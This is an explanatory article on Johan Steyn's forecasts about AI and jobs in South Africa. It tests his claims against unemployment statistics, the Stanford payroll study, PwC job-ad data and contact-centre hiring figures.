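# Johan Steyn on AI, Automation and Jobs in South Africa

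## Who is Johan Steyn, and what is South Africa's unemployment problem?

Johan Steyn is a South African management consultant, columnist and conference speaker who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), automation and work. He founded AIforBusiness.net and calls himself an advocate of human-centred AI, by which he means adopting AI in ways that put people's interests and judgement first. Since about 2020 he has argued that South African firms must automate, that automation threatens many jobs, and that employers, universities and government can limit the harm. He has made this case in the financial newspaper Business Day, on the technology news site ITWeb and in talks. About a third of South Africa's workforce is already unemployed.

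### Steyn's work and who pays for it

Steyn was a consultant at the international professional-services firms Accenture and PwC, and now advises companies through AI for Business. According to *Johan Steyn*, a profile by the speakers' agency HDS Entertainment, his clients have included the banks Absa, Nedbank, Investec and FNB, the insurers Discovery and Liberty, and the retailer Woolworths. The profile also lists Microsoft, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud division AWS, which all sell AI.

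In August 2024, he described his work in PROpulsion's *AI Trends and Challenges for the Future with Johan Steyn* (2024), an episode of a podcast for financial planners. He trains people at companies and universities, consults on strategy, speaks in public and writes. He publishes his articles, a newsletter and videos on his website. He said that the technology itself does not especially excite him and that he speaks "as a father of a 10-year-old more than as an AI guy".

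Some of Steyn's listed titles are out of date. SwissCognitive's *Johan Steyn*, an entry in an AI network's directory of experts, and his author page at BusinessLIVE, Business Day's website, as of September 2025, describe him as a research fellow at Stellenbosch University's School of Data Science and Computational Thinking. HDS Entertainment lists the fellowship as a former post, and it is probably right, since the agency has an interest in showing as many current titles as it can. UCT Graduate School of Business' *Mr Johan Steyn*, a University of Cape Town profile, lists him as course convenor, and HDS Entertainment also lists that post as current. He is also an adjunct professor at the business school of Woxsen University in India.

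Steyn has chaired the special interest group on AI and robotics at the Institute of Information Technology Professionals South Africa (IITPSA), though the dates are harder to establish. SwissCognitive still lists him as chair, but HDS Entertainment does not mention the post, so he may have given it up.

Accounts of Steyn's role in South Africa's national AI strategy vary. PROpulsion called him a "key figure" in its development and said he served on working groups of the National Advisory Council on Innovation and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body. SwissCognitive describes him as advising on the strategy. HDS Entertainment, which markets him, says only that he contributed to work on recommendations for a strategy. That more modest account fits best with what Steyn told PROpulsion, when he described a working group with "quite a lot of people involved",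 including academics, officials and practitioners.

Steyn is a commentator who explains to executives what other people's research means for them, so his forecasts are about as reliable as the studies behind them. He also earns his living from companies that want help with AI, and both fear and enthusiasm about it bring him bookings. HDS Entertainment offers him as a speaker on "AI and the Future of Work" and "Building an AI-Ready Organisation". The media that carry his views also have ties to him. Tredger (2025), in *AI guru Johan Steyn to MC ITWeb AI Summit 2026*, announced him as master of ceremonies for the April 2026 conference of ITWeb, which also publishes his articles. None of this makes him wrong, and he sometimes argues against his own interest, as when he told PROpulsion's listeners to start with the business case and not to "try and AI everything". His honours (Wealth & Finance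 magazine's best AI and robotics consultant in 2019, a finalist for South Africa's IT Personality of the Year in 2022) are evidence of his standing in the industry, but not of the accuracy of his forecasts.

### The unemployment figures

Statistics South Africa (Stats SA), the national statistics office, surveys about 30,000 dwellings every quarter. SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026) reports that Stats SA put the official unemployment rate at 33.7% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 33.6% in the previous quarter. About 16.8 million people had work and 8.6 million were looking for it.

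Stats SA's *Quarterly Labour Force Survey* (2026), in its second-quarter release, counts people aged 15 to 64 as unemployed if they did no work in the survey week, looked for a job or tried to start a business in the previous four weeks, and could have started work that week. People with a job lined up for a definite date need not have looked. Anyone who worked for at least one hour in the week counts as employed. The official unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

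Anyone who stops looking therefore drops out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction. Gibson (2026) reports in *Small increase in unemployment for Q3* that Stats SA counted 3.7 million discouraged job-seekers, people who want work and could start but have stopped looking because there are no jobs nearby, there are none for their skills, or they have lost hope. Another 860,000 people were available but had other reasons for not looking, and 44,000 were looking but could not yet start. Stats SA calls these 4.6 million people the potential labour force.

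Until mid-2025, Stats SA published an expanded unemployment rate, which also counted people who wanted work but had stopped looking. It then switched to LU3, the combined rate of unemployment and potential labour force. Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate* explains that LU3 is close to the expanded rate in concept but slightly broader, because it also counts job-seekers who cannot start work yet. The figure barely changed with the switch, going from a final expanded rate of 42.9% to a first LU3 rate of 42.4% a quarter later. People still use the old name. Daily News' *QLFS Q4 2025* (2026) quotes Roger Solomons of the political party Build One South Africa calling an LU3 figure of 42.1% the "expanded definition". By the third quarter of 2026, LU3 had reached 44.0%.

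An imaginary town of 1,000 adults shows where the ten-point gap comes from. Of these adults, 400 have jobs, 200 are looking for one, 100 want a job but have given up looking, and 300 don't want a job, for example because they are studying, ill or looking after family.

- Official rate: 200 ÷ (400 + 200) = 33.3%
- Expanded rate: (200 + 100) ÷ (400 + 200 + 100) = 42.9%

These proportions are close to South Africa's own. If 50 of the job-seekers give up looking for work, the official rate drops to 150 ÷ 550, or 27.3%, although nobody has found a job. The expanded rate stays at 42.9%.

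Something like the reverse happened in the second quarter of 2026. The official rate rose from 32.7% to 33.6%, yet Stats SA found only 16,000 fewer people in work. The number of discouraged job-seekers fell by 227,000, and LU3 rose by 0.1 of a percentage point. Many people had probably started looking for work again. LU3 and the number of people in work are therefore worth checking before blaming a quarter's rise in the official rate on AI or anything else.

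Among people aged 15 to 34, the official unemployment rate was 47.3% in the third quarter of 2026, slightly lower than before. Kathrada (2026) pointed out in *South Africa's unemployment rate rises to 33.7% in third quarter* that the dip did not come from more young people finding work, since youth employment also fell. This rate too is a share of the labour force rather than of all young people, many of whom are still studying. According to Stats SA's *South Africa’s Youth and the Labour Market in Q1 2026*, 5.6 million of the 21.0 million people in the age group had jobs, 4.7 million were unemployed and 10.6 million were outside the labour force. By that count, the unemployed made up about 22% of everyone aged 15 to 34.

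The rates are higher still for ages 15 to 24, at 58.5% on the official measure and 69.3% on LU3 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Stats SA. The official rate has probably risen since. allAfrica's *South Africa's Jobs Crisis Deepens As 345,000 Join Unemployed* (2026) reported a warning by the union federation COSATU that youth unemployment had passed 62% in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is far too high for the 15-to-34 group, so it presumably refers to ages 15 to 24. The share of young people who are neither working nor in education or training is a measure that avoids the labour-force problem altogether. Stats SA put it at 36.4% of the 10.4 million South Africans aged 15 to 24 in the second quarter of 2026.

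### Why so many people were out of work before AI

Mass unemployment in South Africa is much older than modern AI. In the third quarter of 2015, seven years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the official rate was 25.5% and the expanded rate 34.4%, as Engineering News' *Q3 unemployment rate ticks up to 25.5%, youth most marginalised* records. The World Bank series in FRED's *Youth Unemployment Rate for South Africa* goes back further, and has between 41% and 44% of the labour force aged 15 to 24 out of work in every year from 1991 to 2004. (The World Bank's series and Stats SA's do not join up into one trend line, but the level is plain enough.)

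Slow growth is the most immediate cause. The economy has grown by about 1% a year since the mid-2010s, too slowly to create enough jobs for the people reaching working age. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the working-age population rose by 488,000 while the number of people in work fell by 68,000. Government targets for 2030 were 24 million people in work and an unemployment rate of 6%. The country is more than seven million jobs short of the employment target.

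According to Creamer Media's *Unemployment rate improves to 31.4%* (2026), the number of unemployed people in South Africa rose from 5.2 million to 7.8 million in the ten years to the end of 2025, and the share of them who had been looking for work for a year or more rose from 66.9% to 79.7%. People who are out of work that long gradually lose skills and contacts, and employers tend to be wary of a long gap.

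Weak schooling is another part of the explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, unemployment was 39.2% among people without matric, the school-leaving certificate, and 12.4% among graduates. The rate for people with only matric was also above the national rate. But while a qualification may teach useful skills, it may also just give its holder an advantage over others competing for the same few jobs, in which case getting more people to pass would not lower unemployment.

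Both stem from apartheid. Until 1994, white governments reserved skilled jobs for white workers, spent far less on schools for Black children, and forced millions of Black people to live in townships and rural "homelands" far from work. The figures still show this pattern.

| Second quarter of 2026 | Official rate | LU3 |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 33.6% | 43.8% |
| Black African | 37.6% | 48.0% |
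| Coloured | 23.5% | 34.8% |
| Indian/Asian | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Women | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| Men | 30.3% | 39.4% |
| Eastern Cape | 47.5% | 54.1% |
| Western Cape | 19.5% | 26.1% |

Subtracting these population groups from Stats SA's national totals gives an official unemployment rate of about 9% for white South Africans. The Eastern Cape, the worst-off province, contains two of the former homelands, Transkei and Ciskei.

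Apartheid governments also restricted Black-owned businesses, and South Africa still has fewer very small firms than would be expected for a country with its level of poverty. In much of Africa and South Asia, most people who cannot find a formal job work for themselves as traders, repairers or farmers. South Africa's informal sector employed 3.6 million people in the second quarter of 2026, about one worker in five. In South Africa, people who would be street traders elsewhere are instead looking for jobs or have given up looking.

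South Africa would have a youth unemployment problem even if chatbots had never been invented. The state's National Youth Development Agency (NYDA) responded to the figures in August 2026 by calling youth unemployment a structural economic problem that needs sustained investment and deliberate job creation.

### What AI changes

In a country short of workers, such as Japan, software that does a clerk's job fills a vacancy that employers cannot staff. South Africa has 8.6 million people looking for work and 4.6 million more at the edge of the labour market, and for them the question is whether they can find work at all.

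An insurer with ten claims clerks might buy an AI system that can read claim forms. If it then lets six clerks go, that is displacement, the loss of jobs or tasks to a machine. If it keeps all ten and each settles twice as many claims, that is augmentation, in which a machine makes workers more productive and they keep their jobs. In both cases the clerks have high AI exposure, meaning that AI could do or speed up many of their tasks. Exposure does not always lead to job loss, because the insurer might find the system too expensive or its customers might refuse to deal with it. In the second quarter of 2026, South Africa had about 1.8 million clerks and 830,000 domestic workers. Domestic workers have much lower exposure because current AI systems cannot clean a house.

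The insurer could also keep its ten clerks, use the software to handle any extra business, and stop hiring school-leavers. Nobody would lose a job, so no layoff would appear in any statistic. But the entry-level jobs in which new workers gain their first experience would be gone, and the people who would have filled them would stay out of work. In a labour market like South Africa's, this may matter more than dismissals.

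AI could also increase employment. Cheaper claims handling might let the insurer sell policies to people who could never afford them before, and hire staff to serve them. A good AI assistant might also let people with a poor school education do work that used to require a diploma, which would be very valuable in a country with so many of them. Steyn has tended to expect the worse outcome. In 2024 he told PROpulsion that South Africa could learn from European AI rules but needed its own, partly because of its unemployment, which AI would "possibly" increase.

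## Does Steyn think AI will destroy jobs?

Steyn expects AI to destroy many junior office jobs, but he does not expect work as a whole to disappear. He sounds more worried now than he did in 2021. In his fullest statement, an ITWeb article from November 2025, he argues that AI is taking away the jobs where graduates start their careers. American evidence gives this claim some support, but South African evidence so far gives it very little.

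### How his forecasts have changed

In *Artificial intelligence has a place in the dusty streets of rural SA* (June 2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Steyn counted new jobs among his hopes for AI, along with longer lives, better health and social equality. The horrors he listed at the start were AI weapons, deepfakes and the theft of personal data, and he did not include unemployment among them.

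Steyn did raise job losses in another column that month, *Will workplace technology automation badly affect women, in particular?* He asked whether automation would "replace mostly female workers" and undo what progress women had made. He was writing about robotic process automation (RPA), software that follows fixed rules to do office tasks a person would do on a screen. He called displacement a "burning issue" a few lines after recommending RPA as a way to cut costs.

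The worry was reasonable, because RPA suits clerical work and women do a lot of it. *Who are the Robots Coming For?* (Bhorat, Hill and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2019 women held 39% of wage jobs in South Africa's formal private sector, but 50% of the jobs that consist mainly of routine mental tasks, such as bookkeeping and data entry.

The consultancy McKinsey had expected women to gain. Its paper *How to harness technology for growth in South Africa* (Magwentshu and Rajagopaul, 2019) estimated that technology could create 1.6 million new jobs for women by 2030, partly because physical barriers would matter less. That reasoning fits mines and factories better than offices. For the whole workforce, McKinsey projected that 3.3 million jobs would be lost and 4.5 million gained by 2030, a net gain of 1.2 million. Steyn's early hope of new jobs was therefore in line with what other consultants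 were telling executives.

The McKinsey projection now looks much too hopeful. It accompanied a forecast that technology could add more than a percentage point a year to economic growth, but South Africa's economy has kept growing at only about 1% a year in total. McKinsey also made the projection before the pandemic and before generative AI, which writes text and code and can therefore do some of a graduate's work. The projection still has four years to run, but the 1.2 million is too dated to quote as a current forecast.

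In August 2024 Steyn said that AI would "possibly" raise unemployment. In November 2025 he wrote, without that qualifier, that the first rung of the career ladder "is vanishing". He has also forecast large job losses in an opinion piece about "digital workers". But in *Navigating the move from AI adoption to dependency*, Steyn (2026) worried mainly that managers who rely on AI will lose their own judgement, and he gave no forecast for jobs. He writes columns on many subjects, so some of the apparent shift may be a change of topic.

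Others in South Africa are at least as gloomy. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in November that Benjamin Rosman of Wits University, who chairs the country's AI policy panel, expects AI to cost "ridiculous numbers of jobs".

### The argument about entry-level work

In *Automation and the end of entry-level work*, Steyn (2025) describes the workforce as a triangle, with experienced specialists at the top, managers in the middle, and graduates, assistants and interns at the base. Juniors used to write reports, summarise legal documents, analyse data and manage schedules. AI can now do much of this, so firms hire fewer juniors. Graduates who miss out on a first job also miss the experience employers want for the next one. Steyn fears they will become a "lost middle", "too qualified for manual labour, yet too inexperienced for skilled positions", and that a degree will no longer guarantee employability,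 as he says it once did.

Steyn gives figures only for the fall in hiring. The lost middle is his inference, and he offers no data on what happens to people who miss out on a first job. It may well happen, but firms that stop training juniors will run short of experienced staff in ten years, which gives them a reason to keep hiring some, even though each firm would prefer to let competitors train juniors and then hire them away. The idea that degrees guaranteed work is also too strong for South Africa, where a degree has only ever improved the odds of finding it. A degree still improves those odds a great deal, as the gap in unemployment between graduates and people without matric shows.

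Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He cites the World Bank on Africa's shortage of formal entry-level jobs, but that shortage is much older than generative AI. He also cites the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, which found that 40% of employers expect to cut staff where AI can automate tasks. His article leaves out the same report's forecast, quoted by United Nations University, that 170 million jobs will be created worldwide and 92 million lost, though that forecast may be wrong.

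### The Stanford figure

Steyn's best evidence concerns workers aged 22 to 25. He writes that their employment in occupations with high AI exposure "has fallen by 13%" since 2022. The number comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and since revised. They use payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They rank occupations by AI exposure, divide them into five groups, and track how many people of each age work in each group.

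The economists found that employment of young people in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to employment of young people in less exposed ones, after adjusting for changes at each firm as a whole. Steyn turned this into an absolute fall. A relative fall can happen without anyone losing a job. If exposed occupations employ 100 young people throughout, while other occupations go from 100 to 115, the relative fall is 13%, since 100 ÷ 115 = 0.87.

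In August 2026 the economists switched to a simpler measure that leaves out the adjustment for firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). The gap was 15% on the same measure in July 2025, so Steyn's sentence is closer to the truth now than when he wrote it.

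Several details of the study fit his argument. The gap comes from reduced hiring, and young people now leave exposed jobs at a lower rate than before. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and the economists found no such pattern where people mostly use it as an aid. But total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed group. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) put this growth first in their summary in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

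The economists don't claim to know how much of the gap AI has caused. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18% relative to the least exposed fifth, but this halves to 9% once they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. AI could also have hurt them, because it is good at the sort of written knowledge that universities teach. The two explanations are difficult to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has a graduate share above 35%.

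The pandemic is a further complication, because exposed occupations did unusually well in 2020 and some decline afterwards was likely anyway. Young workers in these occupations have since lost roughly 30 points relative to the least exposed occupations. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier boom, and the other 17 went beyond it.

Critics have also pointed to interest rates, which rose sharply from March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) questioned whether AI was behind the entry-level losses. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. This is a good but incomplete answer, because their measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries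 that make goods. They also conceded that the decline becomes notable only in 2024 when they adjust for changes at each firm, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

The biggest problem for Steyn is that between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13% in the ADP sample but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The margin of error on the 2% includes zero. ADP's sample leans towards large firms and exposed occupations. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so AI is probably responsible for some of it. But the 19% is probably too high for the United States as a whole, and there is no good reason to apply it to South Africa.

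### The British examples

Steyn's other two examples are British. He reports that PwC UK cut its graduate intake in 2025, citing AI and changes to its processes, and that the job site Adzuna found that entry-level vacancies had fallen by nearly a third since ChatGPT's release.

Steyn does not say how large PwC's cut was or how much of it the firm attributed to AI. PwC sells advice on AI, so it has a commercial reason to attribute the cut to efficiency gains from AI rather than to slow business.

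The Adzuna figure shows when vacancies fell but not why. Open University's *Is entry-level IT talent still needed in an AI world?* (2026) mentions a weak economy and higher taxes alongside AI as pressures on junior technology jobs in Britain. The case for blaming AI would be stronger if junior vacancies fell faster than senior ones, and fastest in the occupations most exposed to AI. The size of the fall also depends on which jobs are counted. Fairfull (2025), in *The impact of AI on entry-level jobs*, cites a Financial Times figure of a two-thirds drop for entry-level roles that require a degree, about twice Adzuna's figure.

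The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes better British evidence, from a study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. It also cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible effect on total employment. Steyn's claim is about juniors, so both results are compatible with it.

### Testing the argument on South African jobs

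The most detailed South African study covers the years before generative AI. Bhorat and colleagues, in the 2023 paper behind the figures on women, asked whether machines had been replacing routine work between 2000 and 2019. They took descriptions of what each occupation involves from O*NET, an American database, and matched them to South African labour force surveys. Each occupation received four scores between 0 and 1, for routine mental work, routine manual work, analytical work and work with people. They then combined the scores into an index of how routine the occupation is:

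routine task intensity = ln(average of the two routine scores) − ln(average of the two non-routine scores)

A bookkeeper's scores for routine work, 0.75 and 0.36, average 0.555, and the scores for non-routine work, 0.36 and 0.44, average 0.40. The result is ln(0.555) − ln(0.40), or about 0.33. For a chief executive it is about −1.31. The researchers rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1.

Routine jobs fell from 81% of formal private-sector employment in 2000 to 75% in 2019, and routine manual jobs alone fell from 48.3% to 39.7%. But the number of routine jobs still grew by half, from 4.2 million to 6.3 million. Analytical jobs grew fastest, by 132%, but there were still only 457,000 in 2019. The pattern was much the same among people starting new jobs. So two decades of computerisation changed the mix of jobs without reducing the number in any of the four categories, which is evidence against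 the simplest fears about automation.

It is a poor guide to generative AI, however, because the researchers treated a task as hard to automate if nobody could write explicit rules for it. By that measure, computer programmers, with an analytical score of 0.81, looked safe. The analytical category includes analysing data and interpreting information, which are among the junior tasks that Steyn says AI is taking over. The jobs he worries about are thus the ones that grew fastest before 2019. They are also a small part of the South African labour market, and most of the country's unemployed people were never likely to get them.

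The South African edition of PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) covers more recent years and sorts online job advertisements into four groups by AI exposure. Advertisements peaked in 2023 and then fell in all four groups. By 2025, both the most and the least exposed groups were at about 70% of their 2021 level. PwC concluded that the wider economy was driving the decline and that AI had not yet split the job market as it has in richer countries.

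The figures for the last year are a little less comforting. Between 2024 and 2025, advertisements in the most exposed group fell 40%, from 524,000 to 314,000, while those in the other groups fell 30% to 35%. One year proves little, but Steyn would predict a larger fall in the most exposed group.

PwC also argues that skills are diverging, because the occupations most exposed to AI gained an average of 66 new skills between 2021 and 2025, far more than the least exposed. This is weak evidence because of how PwC counts new skills. A skill is new if it appears in more than ten of an occupation's advertisements in 2025 and in five or fewer in 2021. Occupations with many advertisements pass that test more easily, and the most exposed group has about 60% of the advertisements. PwC's other measure of skill change has a correlation of only 0.18 with AI exposure, so exposure accounts for about 3%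 of the variation. The South African edition also does not separate junior from senior jobs, so it cannot show whether entry-level jobs are disappearing.

Graduate unemployment shows no sign of a collapse either. It was 11.8% in the first quarter of 2023 and 11.7% in the first quarter of 2025, according to allAfrica's *AI Job Threats*, and 12.2% in the first quarter of 2026, according to IT-Online. Comparing the same quarter is best because the rate jumped by three points between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. The figures cover graduates of all ages, so the youngest could be worse off. Some employers also say they cannot find juniors. iAfrica describes a 2025 report by Collective X that counted more than 118,000 unfilled digital jobs in South Africa, 41,000 of them junior. Those vacancies are little use to a law graduate who can't code, but they suggest that employers still wanted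 beginners.

*Technology, Automation, and Employment in South Africa* (Nkwenkwe and Khumalo, 2026) reviews earlier South African research, which found efficiency gains and limited job growth at some firms, but risks of displacement and greater inequality across the wider labour market.

### Hiring freezes and retrenchment law

Brainstorm's *The AI will see you now* (2026) reported in September that South Africa had not yet seen mass corporate layoffs directly linked to AI. This is consistent with Steyn's view, which is mainly about jobs that firms never fill.

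Capitec, the country's largest retail bank, is the clearest local example. Its chief executive, Graham Lee, told TechCentral in April 2026 that AI was making staff more effective and that the bank could keep growing, possibly abroad, "without having to scale up in our headcount". Lee said the aim was not to reduce staff. To keep its headcount steady, a bank has to replace the people who leave, so it may still hire beginners. Beginners would be worse off if it stopped replacing leavers. A firm of 1,000 people that loses 8% of its staff each year and replaces nobody would have about 780 after three years, without dismissing anyone.

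South African law allows employers to retrench workers, meaning to dismiss them for business reasons, because of technological change. Under section 189 of the Labour Relations Act, an employer must first consult the workers, explain why it is introducing AI, disclose which jobs are at risk and consider alternatives such as retraining or transfers. An employer that leaves posts empty when people resign or retire has none of these duties. The labour lawyer Patrick Deale told TechCentral that this was the "least risky way" for a firm to cut its workforce. He knew of no AI retrenchment case that had reached the labour court or the CCMA, the state body that handles workplace disputes.

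Executives' accounts of what AI is doing for their firms also call for some caution. TechCentral describes a suspicion of "AI washing", in which firms attribute job cuts they would have made anyway to AI because investors like that explanation. The payments company Block blamed AI when it cut more than 4,000 jobs in February 2026, yet afterwards it had far more staff than at the end of 2019. Lee's remarks may also be partly salesmanship.

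A better test would be to look at who is getting hired. Bhorat and colleagues used the labour force surveys to count people who had started their job within the past year, but their count stopped at 2019. Repeating it for 2022 to 2026, by age and AI exposure, would show whether South African firms are turning away beginners as Steyn describes.

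## What does he ask of employers?

Steyn asks South African employers to automate quickly, but not to make job cuts the main aim. A firm can do both if it can find more work for its existing staff. If it can't, successful automation leaves it with more people than it needs, and Steyn gives it few reasons to keep them.

### Automate, but not to cut jobs

In 2019, Steyn said, "Every business should become a software-driven organisation" (Doyle, 2019, *Building an AI-powered organisation*). In 2020, he told a webinar that South African firms had fallen behind in adopting RPA and had to catch up before they could think about more advanced AI. IT-Online also reported his claim that bots could pay for themselves within 12 months. In an advertisement for a webinar he moderated in April 2021, IITPSA (2021) argued that firms had to automate their front and back offices rapidly so that the country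 could compete for international business. The advertisement also warned of "likely job losses". The wording is the institute's, but Steyn chaired its AI group and probably agreed with it.

In 2020 Steyn thought that bots might one day make up as much as 20% of the workforce in some roles, but that they would more likely slow recruitment than cause mass dismissals. He meant this as reassurance, but five years later slower recruitment had become his main worry.

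In another IT-Online report, undated but apparently from May or June 2022 judging by its post number, Steyn said that many organisations automate mainly to reduce headcount, which he called "ethically wrong" because of the harm to workers and their families. But his rule is about motive, so an insurer that automates to settle claims faster and then finds it needs fewer clerks has not clearly broken it.

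He also argued that firms which cut staff may need experienced people again when they grow. *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, mentions a few prominent companies that dismissed their call-centre workers and rehired them shortly afterwards. The argument is strongest for specialists who are hard to replace and much weaker for junior clerks, because an employer who needs clerks again will have plenty of applicants.

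Steyn also makes the practical argument that automation projects often disappoint. By June 2022 he had turned against RPA. *Industry expert predicts demise of robotic process automation* (Mungadze, 2022) reports that he called it "fundamentally limited" and predicted that it would disappear. He complained that firms had been "automating tasks not value streams", a value stream being the whole chain of steps that gets a product to a customer. If software enters a claim in seconds but the claim then waits two weeks for an assessor, the customer gains almost nothing. His change of mind was only partial, because he had already warned in 2020 that RPA could not repair a badly designed process and that bots stop working when nobody updates them. In *Machine learning, automation and common sense* (2022), he partly blamed technology departments that ran these projects with little understanding of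 the business.

He backed this up with surveys. Doyle (2022), in *The promises and perils of the algorithmic automation era*, quotes his figure that 80% of businesses had not had the returns they expected. In *AI's productivity paradox* (March 2023), Steyn cited a Deloitte survey in which only 38% of respondents reported moderate to substantial benefits from automation. The law firm Webber Wentzel's *Automation, restructuring and fairness* concludes that cutting jobs on the assumption of large gains is poor risk management, and cites a 2025 MIT report in which about 5% of company AI pilots had a measurable effect on profit.

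That is sound advice for an employer who is about to dismiss people before the software works, but it gives no reason to keep them once it does. None of these figures compares firms that kept their staff with firms that didn't, and all of them predate the AI agents of 2026.

### How to go about it

Steyn's advice on method has hardly changed. At the institute's first webinar in the series, ChannelWise reported, he said employers should start from a business problem and only then look for technology. He then wants them to talk to the people who do the work. At a later forum, according to ITWeb, he said executives feel they have to "AI everything" but often have little idea what happens "in the trenches", so they automate the wrong things. Some problems need no new technology, and he argued for "de-automation" where a firm has automated something it should have left alone. He next recommends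 a small pilot, and retraining for the staff whose work will change.

Suppose an insurer takes three weeks to settle a claim. Its managers want a chatbot, but the clerks know most of the delay comes from missing documents. The insurer could run a small pilot that checks each claim for missing documents on the day it arrives. If the pilot works, the insurer can train the clerks to handle disputed claims in the time they save.

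The weak point is the conversation with the clerks. By explaining how they do their jobs, they help the insurer automate those jobs, and Steyn told the forum that people react badly to the slightest hint that their jobs will be affected. A promise of no dismissals for, say, two years would give them a reason to be frank, but he did not ask employers for one. He relies instead on persuasion, as his article about "digital workers" shows.

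### The article on "digital workers"

CLEVVA is a South African company that sells software for answering customers' questions when the answers follow set rules. In an undated opinion piece on its website, *Mitigating the societal impact of the digital workforce*, Steyn calls digital workers "undoubtedly the way of the future", says the technology is ready for large-scale use, and praises CLEVVA for transforming customer service. Later in the piece, he forecasts "large-scale employment losses" from the next generation of AI and says the evidence points this way, but cites none. He also expects better-educated people to gain more from automation, which in South Africa would widen a gap that is already very large.

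Steyn can consistently recommend a technology and expect it to eliminate jobs, but his article falls short of what its title promises. He tells managers to put people first, listen to workers' fears, agree on the business case and start small. A good change management plan, he writes, "will ensure people will cooperate". This advice might make a project run more smoothly, but it does nothing for workers who cooperate and then lose their jobs.

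Steyn writes in his personal capacity, according to the article, and there is no sign that CLEVVA paid him. Still, CLEVVA had an obvious reason to publish the article, and his praise is no substitute for testing the product.

### Contact centres

Steyn's CLEVVA article predicts that software will take over the rules while agents specialise in "the psychology of the customer experience". Contact centres, which handle customers' calls and messages, are a good place to test this prediction. They employ many young people without degrees, and nearly 100,000 people worked in them in Cape Town alone in 2025, according to Daily Maverick's *Don't bot against the human touch*.

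So far the division of labour looks much as he described. Business Day's *AI won't kill SA's entry-levels jobs* (2026) presents research by two non-profits, The Bridgespan Group and Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator. In their example, an AI tool listens to a call, suggests replies, flags possible quality problems and helps write the notes afterwards. The agent's training now focuses less on basic checks and more on judgement and empathy. Managers at CCI, Africa's largest contact-centre company, told Daily Maverick in August 2025 that most of their calls were emotional and complicated, and that AI would soon fail on an airline account that used 27 systems. Bruce von Maltitz, head of the contact-centre technology firm 1Stream, said none of its South African customers were cutting jobs because of AI, though he had good reason to be reassuring because his firm sells to them.

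Hiring figures for 2025 support them. BPESA's *Business services job opportunities on the rise* counted 26,346 new South African jobs serving customers abroad, the most since 2018 and 28% more than the total of its provincial figures for 2024. Young people filled about 90% of them. ITWeb reported that 71% of new positions in the last quarter of 2024 were frontline jobs on the phone, so hiring was not limited to specialists. But BPESA, the industry's own association, leaves out centres that serve South African customers, so a local bank could halve its call centre without changing the figure.

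Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, found 5.3% fewer people working in call centres worldwide than at the peak in December 2023. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, call centres grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT came out. Since then they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. AI is a likelier one, although the timing alone can't rule out other kinds of cost-cutting.

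Both sets of figures can be right if South Africa is winning a larger share of a smaller market. In August 2026, Fortune quoted the economist Emma Harrington on one way this could happen. She said that AI that makes language easier to trade also makes it easier to move work between countries. The French company TP is doing something similar. It opened a Cape Town centre for 3,500 staff in 2025, with plans for 10,000, and is also seeking savings of €150 million to €170 million a year from AI and other cost cuts. South Africa can benefit from this for some years, but its share cannot keep growing forever.

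Bridgespan and Harambee modelled two futures for the industry. With good training and redesigned jobs, it could have more than 500,000 jobs by 2035. If firms use AI mainly to save on wages, the figure is 250,000 to 290,000. The scenarios differ in how firms adopt AI, how demand grows and how well the industry prepares, but not in how capable AI becomes, so they are little guide to what happens if AI learns to handle the difficult calls too.

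Agents who leave the industry seldom move up. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8% of those who changed jobs went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. An employer who follows Steyn's advice to retrain people should therefore have a particular job in mind for them.

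### Which skills stay human?

Steyn argues for keeping people because he believes they have qualities that machines lack. He headlined an October 2022 column *Experience cannot be automated*. In *Beyond algorithms*, in March 2024, he wrote that AI could not "yet" match human empathy, creativity and emotional intelligence. By November 2025 he sounded more certain, writing that machines "lack conscience" and that AI could summarise a legal document perfectly but could not exercise moral judgement.

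This is out of date as a description of what AI can do. In late 2026 an AI system can hold a spoken conversation, notice that a caller is upset, apologise, and explain a decision patiently at any hour. It can also talk through a moral dilemma and recommend a course of action. It may feel nothing, but a caller who has missed a flight mainly wants to be rebooked. The case for experience is a little stronger, because much of what a veteran employee knows has never been written down. However, following Steyn's advice to consult staff would put some of that knowledge in writing, where AI could use it.

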